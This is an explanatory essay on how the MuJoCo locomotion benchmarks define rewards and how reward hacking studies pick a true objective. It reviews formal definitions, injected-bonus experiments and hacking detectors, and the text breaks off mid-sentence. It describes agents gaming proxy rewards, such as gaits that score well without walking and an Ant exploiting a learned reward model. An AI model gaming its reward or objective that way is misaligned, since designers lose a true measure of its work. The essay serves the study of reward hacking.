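# Defining intended behavior in simulated locomotion tasks for reward hacking research

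## What do the locomotion benchmarks reward, and what do they leave unsaid?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Simulated walking and running are among the standard test problems. A physics simulator computes how a jointed body moves, a neural network drives the joints, and a formula that a person wrote scores the result many times a second. Researchers use these tasks to compare learning algorithms, which requires only a score. They also use them to study reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the formula while doing poorly at what its designer wanted. Studying reward hacking also requires a statement of what the designer wanted, and the benchmarks provide very little information about that.

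The basic vocabulary is short. At each time step the agent receives the state of its surroundings, which for a simulated body means positions, joint angles and velocities. It responds with an action, here a set of torques (twisting forces) at the joints, and gets back a number, the reward. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses its actions. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards over it. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an early neural-network method for such tasks, DDPG, and trained it on a discounted return:

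R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. They set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. Training usually maximizes this kind of discounted return, while papers usually report benchmark scores as undiscounted sums of rewards.

The reward formula is a proxy reward that stands in for the true objective, which is whatever the designer wants. If the designer wants a biped to walk but the formula rewards speed, a biped that learns to bound forward on both feet may get a high return without walking.

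Describing such a difference requires three words from the study of animal movement. A stride is one full cycle of a leg, from one touchdown of its foot to the next. It consists of stance, when the foot is on the ground, and swing, when the foot moves through the air. None of the reward formulas below contains a term for stride, stance or swing.

### Five bodies and their formulas

The most familiar versions of these tasks run in the physics simulator MuJoCo and come with Gymnasium, the library that succeeded OpenAI Gym. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes the library as a standard interface between environments and training algorithms. The Farama Foundation maintains the library and documents each simulated body on its own page.

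Three of the five benchmark bodies move only in a vertical plane. Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* describes a cat-like runner with nine rigid parts, including one back leg and one front leg, and motors at six joints. The body in Farama Foundation's *Hopper* has a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a single foot, with three motors. Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* adds a second leg to the hopper, for seven parts and six motors. The other two bodies move in three dimensions. The quadruped in Farama Foundation's *Ant* has a torso, four jointed legs and eight motors, stands 75 cm tall and weighs 911 grams. Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* describes a figure with arms, legs, a flexible waist and 17 motors.

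The table gives the default rewards and ending rules for the current version, v5. Here v is forward speed in meters per second, ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared actions, and ‖F‖² is the sum of the squared contact forces on the body. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps unless an ending rule ends it sooner, but the simulated time per step differs between bodies.

| Body | Reward at each step | The episode ends early if | Full episode |
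|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | v − 0.1‖a‖² | never | 50 s |
| Hopper | 1 + v − 0.001‖a‖² | torso height falls to 0.7 m, torso angle reaches 0.2 radians either way, or another state value reaches ±100 | 8 s |
| Walker2d | 1 + v − 0.001‖a‖² | torso height leaves the range 0.8 to 2.0 m, or torso angle reaches 1 radian either way | 8 s |
| Ant | 1 + v − 0.5‖a‖² − 0.0005‖F‖² | torso height leaves the range 0.2 to 1.0 m, or a state value is no longer finite | 50 s |
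| Humanoid | 5 + 1.25v − 0.1‖a‖² − 0.0000005‖F‖², with a cap on the contact term | torso height leaves the range 1.0 to 2.0 m | 15 s |

The constant 1 or 5 is a "healthy reward", which the body receives on every step that does not break an ending rule, even if it stands still. A Hopper that balances on the spot for a whole episode scores nearly 1,000, and a Humanoid nearly 5,000. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), by John Schulman and colleagues, used early versions of the hopper and walker with a similar bonus, and warned alongside its learning curves that a policy could reach a certain score by standing balanced, with no forward velocity.

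The rules for ending an episode come closest to specifying posture in these tasks, but some are much stricter than others. Hopper's torso must stay within about 11 degrees of upright, while Walker2d's can lean up to 57 degrees either way, enough to run bent far forward. For Ant and Humanoid, the rules restrict only torso height. An Ant on its back still counts as "healthy" as long as the center of its torso is between 20 cm and 1 m off the ground.

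The penalties on action vary even more. Each Walker2d action lies between −1 and 1, so the control cost cannot exceed 0.006 per step, which an extra 6 millimeters per second of speed would offset. An Ant that pushes all eight joints to the limit loses 4 points per step. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends that people using their own robot start the control-cost weight at 0 and increase it as needed, so these weights should not be read as estimates of how much effort ought to matter.

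The tasks have also changed between versions, so a claim about what "the Walker2d reward" encourages needs a version number. In versions 2 to 4 of Walker2d, the left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9, so a limp in an older study may be partly due to this difference. Ant-v4 left out the contact penalty by default, and a bug in Humanoid-v4 kept it at zero. Before v5, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid gave the healthy reward even on steps when the body was unhealthy.

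### What a HalfCheetah return of 10,000 means

HalfCheetah has the simplest formula of the five, so it is the easiest place to see how much a score reveals. Suppose a policy earns a return of 10,000 over the full 1,000 steps. Its mean reward per step is then 10, and

mean speed = 10 + 0.1 × (mean of ‖a‖²).

Each of the six actions is between −1 and 1, so ‖a‖² is between 0 and 6 and the control cost is between 0 and 0.6. The mean speed is therefore between 10 and 10.6 m/s, about the average pace of the men's 100-meter world record. Over 50 simulated seconds, the body covers between 500 and 530 meters.

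So the return fixes the speed to within 6 percent. It fixes almost nothing else, and the reason is in the arithmetic. The forward reward at each step is the distance covered in that step divided by 0.05 seconds. Add up 1,000 such terms and every intermediate position cancels, which leaves

return = 20 × (final position − starting position) − 0.1 × (sum of ‖a‖² over all steps).

In HalfCheetah, two runs that start and finish at the same points, with the same total of squared actions, get exactly the same return, even if one gallops and the other slides the whole way on its back. Discounting can make the returns differ, because early progress then counts for more than late progress, but it does not make posture part of the reward. Torso angle is among the 17 numbers the policy receives as input, but the reward does not use it. HalfCheetah also has no rule that ends an episode early, so turning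 over lowers the return only if it slows the body down. Whether a HalfCheetah can move fast upside down depends on the simulated body, and researchers have documented gaits as odd as that one.

The Farama Foundation's documentation describes the goal as making the cheetah run forward "as fast as possible". Only the word "run" hints at a gait, and the page doesn't define it or mention a trot, bound or gallop. By the literal wording, a policy that covers 530 meters by somersaulting does well if somersaulting counts as running, and the documentation gives no way to decide whether it does.

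For the other bodies, the stated goal is sometimes more specific than the reward formula. The hopper's goal is to make forward hops. MO-Gymnasium, a sister library for tasks with several goals, splits the hopper's reward into forward progress, jump height and control cost, and Farama Foundation's *mo hopper* recovers the standard task by giving jump height a weight of zero. The standard task therefore gives a low shuffle the same reward as a high bound at equal speed and effort. The Ant is supposed to coordinate its four legs, but a policy that drags one of them gets the same reward if its speed and penalties are the same. The Humanoid's goal is to "walk forward as fast as possible", but people run when they want to move as fast as possible, so the instruction to walk conflicts with the instruction to maximize speed.

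Walker2d shows the gap between intended and rewarded behavior most clearly. Farama Foundation says the second leg lets the robot "walk forward instead of hop", but the reward formula is the same as Hopper's, including every constant. Hopping therefore earns the same reward as walking at the same speed and control cost.

### Early signs of an unwritten preference

The people who first trained neural networks on these bodies cared whether the walker walked or hopped. In their 2015 experiments, Schulman and colleagues rewarded the swimmer and the hopper for forward speed, with a tiny penalty on effort, and gave the hopper a bonus for staying up. For the walker they also added a penalty for landing hard on its feet, which was meant, according to *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, to produce "a smooth walk rather than a hopping gait". Lillicrap and colleagues adopted the idea for their locomotion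 tasks later that year, aiming for "smooth rather than hopping gaits".

That remark appears in a supplement, in a paragraph about reward functions. The task list in the same supplement omits it and describes the walker's task as moving forward as quickly as possible without falling down or pitching its torso too far forward or backward. A reader who knew only that description would have no reason to score a hopping walker lower. Hopping is physically possible and works well for kangaroos, but the researchers had a picture of how a two-legged body ought to move and penalized departures from it. Both papers scored the learned policies by total reward, and videos of the gaits were put online.

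The current Walker2d formula has no impact term, and Ant's is weak. The software clips each of Ant's 78 contact-force values to between −1 and 1 before squaring it, so the penalty cannot exceed 78 × 0.0005, or 0.039 per step. Once a force passes the clipping limit, landing harder does not increase its penalty. An Ant can offset the maximum penalty by moving about 4 centimeters per second faster.

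Later researchers have also added their own reward terms, but not all the same ones. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) trains the MuJoCo hopper with penalties on torque and body orientation, the latter to encourage an upright body, and compares the result with a hopper trained on Gymnasium's default reward. The default rule already ends the episode at a tilt of 0.2 radians, but this evidently did not keep the body upright enough for the paper's purposes. In 2015 the concern was soft landings, and here it is low torque and upright posture. These additions are fair evidence that users of the benchmarks want more than the formulas reward, but poor evidence that they all want the same thing. A reward hacking study that appeals to what "everyone" means by walking would have to choose among these preferences or defend its own.

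### Target speeds in the DeepMind Control Suite

The other widely used family of tasks, the DeepMind Control Suite, dates from 2018 and also runs in MuJoCo. *V-Simba* (2026) still calls it a standard benchmark and tests on 18 of its tasks. Unlike Gymnasium, the suite sets a target speed and keeps locomotion rewards between 0 and 1 at every step, so a 1,000-step episode has a maximum return of 1,000. The reward for speed rises as the body approaches the target, reaches 1 there, and stays at 1 at higher speeds.

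*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the reward for the suite's cheetah as proportional to forward velocity up to 10 m/s. The cap removes the incentive to run faster than that, and so removes one incentive for extreme movement. Below the cap, neither this formula nor Gymnasium's includes a term for posture.

The other bodies do have posture terms. The suite's walker is rewarded for keeping its torso upright as well as for speed. According to *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026), the quadruped's reward for walking and running is the product of an uprightness term and a velocity term. This product falls toward zero when either term does, so a quadruped moving quickly on its back earns almost nothing, even though falling over does not end the episode. In Gymnasium's Ant, by contrast, the reward for speed does not depend on the body's orientation.

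This improves the specification, but it constrains only the torso, not the legs. The task names can be misleading here. *Quadruped Domain*, a modified copy of the suite's code, sets the target at 0.5 m/s for walking and 5 m/s for running, and a comment in the code describes these as "Horizontal speeds above which the move reward is 1". Any upright movement at 0.5 m/s or more therefore gets full reward on the walking task, including a gallop at 5 m/s. The humanoid's speed term is even looser. In ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*, a port of the suite's task to another simulation package, the term measures horizontal speed regardless of direction, so running backward or sideways earns as much reward as running forward.

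The suite also gives reason to doubt that the body alone determines what counts as good movement. *The Laplacian Keyboard* uses a "flip" task for the planar walker, in which the reward depends on the torso's angular momentum and not on translational speed. The physics is the same as in the running task, and only the reward differs. A walker that somersaults across the floor succeeds at the flip task, though most people would consider the same movement a failure in the running task.

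Much of the field treats the reward formula as the objective, so it doesn't need to define intended behavior separately. Preference-based reinforcement learning, for example, trains an agent from comparisons between pairs of behaviors instead of a score, and *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* calls the suite's formulas the "ground truth reward". This is reasonable when an experiment measures how well a method recovers a known score. In a study of reward hacking, it would make the proxy reward and the true objective identical, so no policy could score well on one and badly on the other.

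## Where do reward hacking studies get their true objective?

Researchers who study reward hacking in these tasks need a measure of behavior other than the training reward. Some deliberately corrupt the original reward for training and treat the uncorrupted version as the true objective. Others ask experts to name an objective, or judge policies by a separate, simpler score. The formal definitions of reward hacking don't settle which approach is right, because they apply only once a true reward has been chosen.

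### Definitions that begin with the true reward

In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J(π, R) for the expected return of a policy π under a reward R. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J(π, R₁) < J(π′, R₁) and J(π, R₂) > J(π′, R₂).

Two rewards are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a change of policy that increases one reward never decreases the other.

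Their example is a household robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks one clean room above two. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Roughly, it is safe to leave things out of a reward when their combined value is less than that of any single thing that remains.

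Gymnasium's reward formulas leave out posture and footfall, and whether this is safe depends on how much the designer cares about them. Suppose one Walker2d policy walks at 3 m/s and another hops at 4 m/s with the same control penalty. The benchmark ranks the hopping policy higher. A designer who would give up 2 m/s to get a walk ranks the walking policy higher, so the benchmark's reward and the designer's are hackable. A designer who would give up only 0.5 m/s agrees with the benchmark about this pair. The definition of hackability gives an exact answer in both cases, but only after someone has specified how much speed the designer would give up for a walk.

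Skalse and colleagues also proved that hackability is nearly universal. Over the set of all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or they rank all policies in the same order. The argument is easiest to follow for policies that can remember a coin flip:

1. Suppose two non-constant rewards are unhackable. Then some policy is best by both, and some policy is worst by both.
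2. Flip a weighted coin at the start of the episode to decide which of these two to follow. As the weight changes, the expected return slides from worst to best.
3. Any third policy therefore matches one mixture under R₁ and one mixture under R₂.
4. If those mixtures had different weights, a mixture with a weight in between would beat the third policy by one reward and lose to it by the other, which contradicts step 1.
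5. So the weights agree for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

The full theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, which MuJoCo does not have, but the coin argument requires only a best and a worst policy. So in practice, a benchmark reward is hackable relative to almost any true objective that includes gait. Hackability is a property of two rewards, however, so it doesn't establish whether a particular HalfCheetah is hacking. Skalse and colleagues mention a cartwheeling HalfCheetah that moved well enough to break the simulator as an example of a sudden change in behavior, but they don't state a true reward under which cartwheeling would be bad.

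Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition that could classify a policy. They also wanted to exclude rewards that nobody would pick. Training an agent on the negative of the true reward makes the true reward fall, but they would not call this hacking, because the negative was never a reasonable proxy. They solve both problems with a base policy, a known and acceptable way of doing the task. A reward R̃ counts as a proxy for R if the two have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

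r = E[ (R̃ − mean of R̃)(R − mean of R) ] / (σ̃σ)

Here σ̃ and σ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. A policy π trained on the proxy is hacking if it does worse than the base policy by the true reward:

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R).

In one traffic simulation, the true objective is a short average commute and the proxy is average vehicle speed. Under ordinary human driving, faster traffic means shorter commutes. An agent trained to maximize average speed learned to park on the on-ramp, which kept highway traffic moving fast but left the cars behind it waiting indefinitely. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs for each task in that study.

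| Task | Base policy | True reward of the base policy | True reward after training on the proxy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | imitation of a standard model of human driving | −2,280 | −57,380 |
| Pandemic response | imitation of hand-written and real government strategies | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin dosing | imitation of a tuned insulin controller | −72,600 | −599,000 |
| Chatbot training | language model fine-tuned on example responses | 16.37 | 9.16 |
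| Tomato-watering grid game | policy trained on the true reward, plus 10% random actions | 5.86 | 2.35 |

### What base policy would a HalfCheetah have?

None of these five tasks involves locomotion. Most are jobs that people already did before anyone trained an agent, such as driving cars, dosing insulin and imposing lockdowns. There is no comparable practice for HalfCheetah, because no animal has its body and no operator has ever had to control one.

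A policy that acts at random is easy to get but is a very weak standard. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, trained Ant and HalfCheetah policies on data from random actions and then froze them. The frozen policies did much worse than policies that kept learning. Almost any behavior that makes steady progress, including a cheetah sliding on its back, would meet a standard set by such a weak base policy.

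A half-trained policy from the benchmark would set a higher standard, but its gait would come from the reward under examination. That would make it a circular criterion, meaning a test of intended behavior whose content or cutoff comes from the reward or the policies being judged. A hand-built walking controller is the closest match to the insulin controller, but its builder would have to decide beforehand that the body should walk rather than hop, and the benchmarks leave that decision open.

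Even a good base policy gives only a threshold for the true reward, which researchers still have to define. For example, the base policy might be a HalfCheetah that runs upright at 1.5 m/s, and another policy might slide on its back at 10 m/s. If the true reward is distance, the sliding policy scores far above the base policy. If the true reward counts only distance covered on the feet, the sliding policy scores zero and is hacking, even though the base policy is the same.

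Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing a policy for visiting states that the base policy rarely visits, and they prove that a suitable penalty protects against doing worse than the base policy. But a walker has to visit such states to run well, so the penalty can also discourage intended behavior. Opryshko and colleagues tested for this problem in four grid games. For each of ten training runs, they checked whether any penalty strength would rank the intended policy above both the hacking policy and the cautious base policy. In one game, no strength did so in any run. In another, at least one strength did so in 0 to 60 percent of runs, depending on how they built the policies and measured the difference. They did not repeat this check on Ant or HalfCheetah, where running and walking would make a natural test.

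### Hacking one update at a time

Opryshko and colleagues avoid the base policy by comparing each policy with its predecessor. With R as the training reward and R* as the intended reward, an update from π to π′ induces reward hacking if

J(π′, R) > J(π, R) but J(π′, R*) < J(π, R*).

This definition applies Skalse and colleagues' inequalities to two consecutive policies. It suits a training algorithm that must accept or reject each update as it comes, but it classifies some harmless updates as hacking. Suppose a HalfCheetah slows from 9.0 to 8.9 m/s while its sum of squared actions falls from 4 to 2. Its benchmark reward per step rises from 8.6 to 8.7, so the update counts as reward hacking if the true objective is speed alone. Yet a cheetah that learns from the start to slide on its back, and slides a little faster after each update, is never classified as hacking if R* is distance.

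Some definitions compare pairs of rewards. Others compare a policy with a base policy or with earlier versions of itself. All of them need R* or its equivalent as an input, and for a walking robot that input is the hardest part to specify.

### Adding a bonus to the benchmark

Researchers can get two measures from one benchmark by keeping its formula as the true objective and adding an artificial bonus to the training reward. Pursuing the bonus then counts as hacking by definition. Opryshko and colleagues did this with the v5 versions of Ant and HalfCheetah and with a robot-arm task.

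Their Ant receives a bonus whenever its total contact force exceeds 400 and its forward speed exceeds 3.5 m/s. The bonus is ten times the contact force, so it is always more than 4,000. The ordinary reward at 3.5 m/s is at most 4.5 per step, or 4,500 over a full episode. One hard landing above that speed is therefore worth almost as much as a full episode of running at 3.5 m/s. Gymnasium's contact penalty is too small to offset the bonus.

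Their HalfCheetah receives a bonus when its front tip drops below a height of −0.23 while it moves faster than 6 m/s. The bonus is one point for each millimeter below zero, which is evidently set above the floor, so it comes to at least 230 points per step, compared with an ordinary reward of about 6. The researchers present both bonuses as sensor faults: an overloaded motion sensor on the Ant, and an optical speed sensor too close to the ground on the HalfCheetah.

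They used these tasks to test a safeguard for TD3, a common learning algorithm that stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly. When the reward in a new piece of experience differs from the agent's prediction by 2 points or more, the safeguard makes two copies of the agent and trains one with the new experience and one without it. It then scores both copies with the agent's current estimates of reward and future return, and keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

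Over ten training runs per task, plain TD3 pursued the bonuses, while TD3 with the safeguard performed about as well on the unmodified reward as an "Oracle" agent trained on that reward directly. On HalfCheetah, the safeguarded agent's average was slightly below the Oracle's but within the 95 percent confidence interval. On Ant, plain TD3 ended with a lower evaluation return than the Oracle. The researchers suspect that pursuing hard contacts makes policies brittle and unstable, so some of the shortfall may come from failed learning rather than a successful hack.

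A simpler defense did nearly as well. The researchers trained a reward model on the early random data, froze it, and trained the agent on its predictions instead of the corrupted reward. On average, this also matched the Oracle on both bodies, but with a few more bad runs. Three of ten HalfCheetah runs ended below the worst Oracle run, compared with one of ten for the safeguard. The results on these two tasks show that an agent can ignore a huge, rare bonus, but not that it needs an elaborate method to do so.

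The safeguard needs early data free of hacking to identify the intended behavior. For Ant and HalfCheetah, random actions were enough, although they contain no information about how a cheetah should run. They work because the intended behavior is whatever scores well on Gymnasium's formula, and random actions almost never trigger the bonus.

The method's guarantee has the same limit. Opryshko and colleagues prove that the safeguard rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε, where ε is the largest error in the agent's estimate of true return. Suppose the designer also cares about posture, and this makes the learned reward wrong by up to 1 point per step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and long test runs, ε can reach about 100, so the guarantee covers only losses above 200. A HalfCheetah that earns 10 points per step has a discounted return of about 1,000, so the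 safeguard could accept experience that loses a fifth of that return through bad posture.

Researchers who inject a bonus into the reward know exactly what the flaw is and can measure how much it reduces the true return. However, they must count every gait that the original formula rewards as intended. If a HalfCheetah slides quickly on its back, its behavior counts as intended as long as it doesn't collect the bonus. A cheetah that gallops with its nose low and collects the bonus without losing any distance isn't hacking by the researchers' definition either, because its true return has not fallen.

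Some researchers distinguish reward tampering, in which an agent corrupts the process that produces the reward, from reward gaming, in which the process works as written but the reward formula is poor. Skalse and colleagues consider this distinction imprecise, but it is useful here. A faulty speed sensor is close to tampering, while a strange gait that scores well on a correctly computed reward is gaming. Opryshko and colleagues say their safeguard may admit harmful updates when the agent's reward estimate already assigns high value to the flaw, which can happen when reward terms are badly designed. A safeguard's success against injected bonuses is therefore weak evidence that it would prevent strange gaits.

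### Energy efficiency, chosen by a panel

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) looked for hacking in unmodified benchmarks, which requires a true objective that differs from the reward. They recorded 15,247 episodes across five learning algorithms and 15 environments, including HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper and Ant. They give energy efficiency as the true objective for the MuJoCo bodies.

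In one study, a panel of three reinforcement learning researchers and two industry practitioners chose the objectives by a modified Delphi process, in which experts give ratings over several rounds until they converge. The panelists first proposed objectives independently. Over three rounds, they then rated each objective's relevance from 1 to 5 and explained their ratings in writing. An objective passed if at least four of the five panelists rated it 4 or higher and their agreement beyond chance was high enough.

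This is more care than most studies take, and it produces an objective that can disagree with the benchmark. But the panel voted on relevance, and five people can agree that energy efficiency is relevant to running without agreeing that the designer wanted an efficient gait or that an inefficient one is a hack. The paper also gives no formula for energy efficiency. The choice of formula matters because a body lying still uses the least energy per second, but its energy per meter is undefined. One standard measure is cost of transport, which divides energy by weight and distance.

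Three experts then labeled 2,156 of the episodes as hacking or not. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.847, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that they applied a similar standard, but that standard could still be wrong. They found hacking in 21.3 percent of the episodes overall and in 16.2 percent of the MuJoCo episodes, the lowest rate of any group.

Labeling the other 13,091 episodes by hand would have cost too much, so Shihab and colleagues counted an episode as hacking if at least three of their six automatic detectors flagged it. This gives a hacking rate of 18.4 percent for MuJoCo over the full dataset. They acknowledge that the procedure is circular, treat the full-dataset figures as exploratory, and report the detectors' accuracy only on the expert-labeled episodes.

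Two of the detectors show how the circularity could affect gaits. One flags scores more than three interquartile ranges above the third quartile, and the other flags unusual sequences of actions. A HalfCheetah that learns a much faster but legitimate gallop could trigger both. Each detector compares an episode with others on the benchmark, so it measures novelty, which successful learning also produces.

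### What changed in the 2026 version

The same three researchers published a later version at a computational linguistics conference, with a new method and added experiments on language models. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) reports the same 2,156 labeled episodes, kappa of 0.847 and 16.2 percent MuJoCo rate as the 2025 paper. Both papers also report that the experts had labeled 78.4 percent of the flagged episodes as hacking, and that the system caught 81.7 percent of all the episodes the experts had labeled as hacking. The 2025 paper credits these two accuracy figures to the six detectors, while the 2026 paper credits them to its new stress test, which changes physics settings and other exploitable features to see whether a high score survives.

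The account no longer mentions the expert panel. The paper describes the reinforcement learning tasks as settings "where ground truth is unambiguous" and refers readers to an appendix for the definitions of the true objectives, but that appendix describes rival detection methods instead. According to a different appendix, the researchers tested how much the formula matters by varying the weight on distance in the MuJoCo objective from 0.4 to 0.8. This implies that the objective is a weighted sum of distance and something else, rather than energy efficiency alone. Their estimates of hacking frequency changed by at most 3.2 percent in either direction. If they mean percentage points, that is about a fifth of the MuJoCo rate.

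The new version also reports the experts' agreement for each type of hacking. Agreement was lowest, at 0.756, for "objective misalignment", which covers systematic departures from the intended pattern of behavior. Akter and colleagues explain that telling misaligned behavior from poor behavior requires a judgment about what the designer intended. Strange gaits would often fall into this category, so experts' agreement about them is probably lower than the overall figure of 0.847.

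One case in the paper shows that whether a behavior counts as reward hacking can depend on the chosen objective. A detector flagged a HalfCheetah for moving backward early in training. On review, the researchers called the flag a mistake because the exploration eventually led to a 12 percent gain in energy efficiency, which they considered "legitimate innovation". The benchmark gives negative reward for backward movement, so by its standard this is close to the worst thing the cheetah can do.

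There are also reasons to be careful with the locomotion numbers themselves:

- Both versions describe the 2,156 labeled episodes as "non-hacking" when explaining how they trained a rival detector, although experts labeled 21.3 percent of them, or about 459, as hacking.
- The 2026 paper gives hacking rates for all 20 combinations of four MuJoCo bodies and five algorithms, ranging from 8 to 20 percent. Their plain average is 13.7 percent, below both published MuJoCo rates, so the episodes must have been unevenly spread if all the figures are correct.
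- Two of the five algorithms, DQN and Rainbow, choose from a fixed list of actions, while the MuJoCo bodies take continuous torques. Running them would require dividing the torques into discrete levels, a step that neither version describes.

An energy objective can expose a gait that is fast but wasteful, which the benchmark's control penalties are mostly too small to rule out. But it must also accept any gait that uses little energy. An Ant that lets one leg trail along the ground may save the effort of moving it, and a HalfCheetah that scoots on its belly with two working joints could be more efficient than one at a full gallop. Most people would object to both gaits, but a panel that judged only efficiency would have no reason to reject them.

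### The benchmark formula as a stand-in for human judges

Preference learning studies use the benchmark's reward formula as the true objective so that a program can stand in for the human judge. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), a simulated judge compared pairs of short clips of a MuJoCo body and preferred the one with more benchmark reward. The agent never received that reward. It learned a model of the reward from the judge's choices and trained on the model's predictions. With 700 comparisons, it nearly matched ordinary training on the benchmark reward. Later work, including *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, has kept this setup.

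Here the proxy, a learned model, differs from the true objective, the formula, so an agent can hack the model by finding movements that it scores too highly. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a result that explains how such a model can look sound at first. If its mean squared error on the base policy's states is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. An error of 10 percent of the variance guarantees a correlation of at least 0.9. The guarantee holds only for behavior like the base policy's, and training soon moves the agent away from that.

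Opryshko and colleagues found such a case in the bonus experiments. In one of the ten Ant runs with a frozen reward model, the policy exploited the model's errors. The predicted return rose far above what an Ant could achieve, while performance on the benchmark reward collapsed. Because nobody had introduced this flaw deliberately, it is better evidence of how hacking arises in locomotion than the injected bonus is, though it comes from a single run.

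A simulated judge that applies the reward formula cannot detect a flaw in that formula. If one HalfCheetah slides on its back at 8 m/s and another gallops at 7 m/s with equal effort, the judge always prefers the slider, so an agent that learns to slide has correctly learned the judge's preference. Christiano and colleagues also used human judges on the Ant task and told them to prefer an Ant that was standing upright. The human comparisons trained a better policy than the simulated judge's did, even by the benchmark's own score.

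Laidlaw and colleagues had a similar problem in their chatbot experiment, where they trained a policy on a small reward model and used a larger one as the true objective. They did not train a policy directly on the larger model for comparison, because they had found that a policy could hack that model too with enough optimization.

### Fitness functions for rewards that a language model wrote

Studies of machine-written rewards need a separate score from the start because the reward keeps changing. *Eureka* (Ma et al., 2023) used a language model to write reward functions as code. For each task, it trained policies on a batch of candidate rewards, scored the policies with a fixed fitness function, and returned the results to the language model so it could write better candidates. The fitness function is the true objective, and the written rewards are proxies for it.

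For the Ant and the humanoid, the fitness function was forward progress, measured as the change in distance from one step to the next. This can expose a bad reward function written by the language model. For example, if the function rewards an Ant for lifting its legs, and the Ant stands still and waves them, its reward is high but its fitness is near zero, so the system drops that reward function.

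Progress, however, describes intended behavior even less fully than Gymnasium's formulas do, because it has no term for effort. The written reward may well include terms for posture or smooth movement, but the search keeps them only if they help the body cover ground. Selecting among many candidates also makes flaws in the fitness function matter more. Each round of Eureka produced 16 candidate rewards, and a search ran for five rounds, so the winner was the best of about 80 by distance. If one of those rewards produces an Ant that drags two legs but travels farther than every Ant that trots, the dragging Ant wins the search, and its gait becomes the best available example of the intended behavior.

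## Can a cutoff on return separate walking from exploiting?

The approaches in the previous section all compare the training score with another measure, such as an uncorrupted reward, an energy measure or the distance covered. With a return threshold, the researcher needs only the benchmark's own score and treats policies that score far above a chosen value as exploiting the task. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) used cutoffs of 110 for Walker2d and 42 for Hopper. Both reward formulas are public and short, so simple arithmetic can show what kinds of movement those cutoffs allow.

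### Singha's experiment

Singha wanted to test a training method called Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting (UARD), which lowers the value of actions whose reward is uncertain. The agent keeps five separate estimates of the future reward from each action, and three simulated annotators give noisy ratings of the immediate reward. Write μ for the average of the five estimates, σ_m for the spread among them and σ_h for the spread among the annotators. At the settings Singha used, the agent ranks actions by

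J = μ / (1 + σ_m + σ_h).

An action with an estimated value of 10 scores 10 if there is no disagreement and 2 if the two spreads add up to 4.

The first tests used small grids, where the agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal square. Trap squares give 4 points each but count against the agent under the true objective, so counting trap entries measures hacking independently of the score. On a 10 × 10 grid with three traps, a standard learning algorithm entered traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 episodes, and UARD entered them 274 times.

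UARD's mean reward on that grid was only 1.23 per episode, against about 166 for the standard algorithm. Singha calls the low figure intentional, because most of the points are in the traps. But a successful episode earns at least 2 points (10 for the goal, minus 0.1 for each of up to 80 steps), so UARD must have missed the goal in some episodes. A low score can therefore come from failing at the task as well as from avoiding traps.

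Singha defines reward hacking as exploiting actions for which the proxy reward is much higher than the true reward. Walker2d and Hopper have no trap squares to count, and Singha gives no formula for the true reward of walking, but uses cutoffs on return instead. To set them, Singha trained a reference policy for each body with an extra penalty on joint acceleration, using 20 random seeds. The mean return was 108.3 ± 4.2 on Walker2d and 41.1 ± 3.7 on Hopper, and the cutoffs are slightly above those means.

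Singha then compared UARD with two widely used learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. On Walker2d, PPO and SAC's returns rose to about 350, while UARD's stayed near 110. Singha interpreted the rise as exploitation of irregularities in the simulated physics and UARD's steady return as stable walking. On Hopper, PPO and SAC's returns moved away from the cutoff more gradually, which Singha interpreted as a milder form of the same problem.

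The exploits Singha has in mind are high-frequency joint vibration and leaning postures that increase speed. However, the paper reports no measurement of either in the PPO and SAC policies, so the diagnosis rests on their returns. Measuring vibration would have been cheap. Walker2d's state already includes the velocity of all six joints, and the change from one step to the next gives the acceleration. (The environment clips these velocities to between −10 and 10, so a study of fast vibration would need the raw values from the simulator.)

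### A minimum that became a maximum

Singha attributes the figure of 110 to the literature on constrained reinforcement learning, citing *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015). The survey doesn't contain this threshold or discuss Walker2d, Hopper or MuJoCo. Its examples include helicopter control, grid worlds and a tax collection system in New York State.

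The survey does discuss return thresholds, but they have the form

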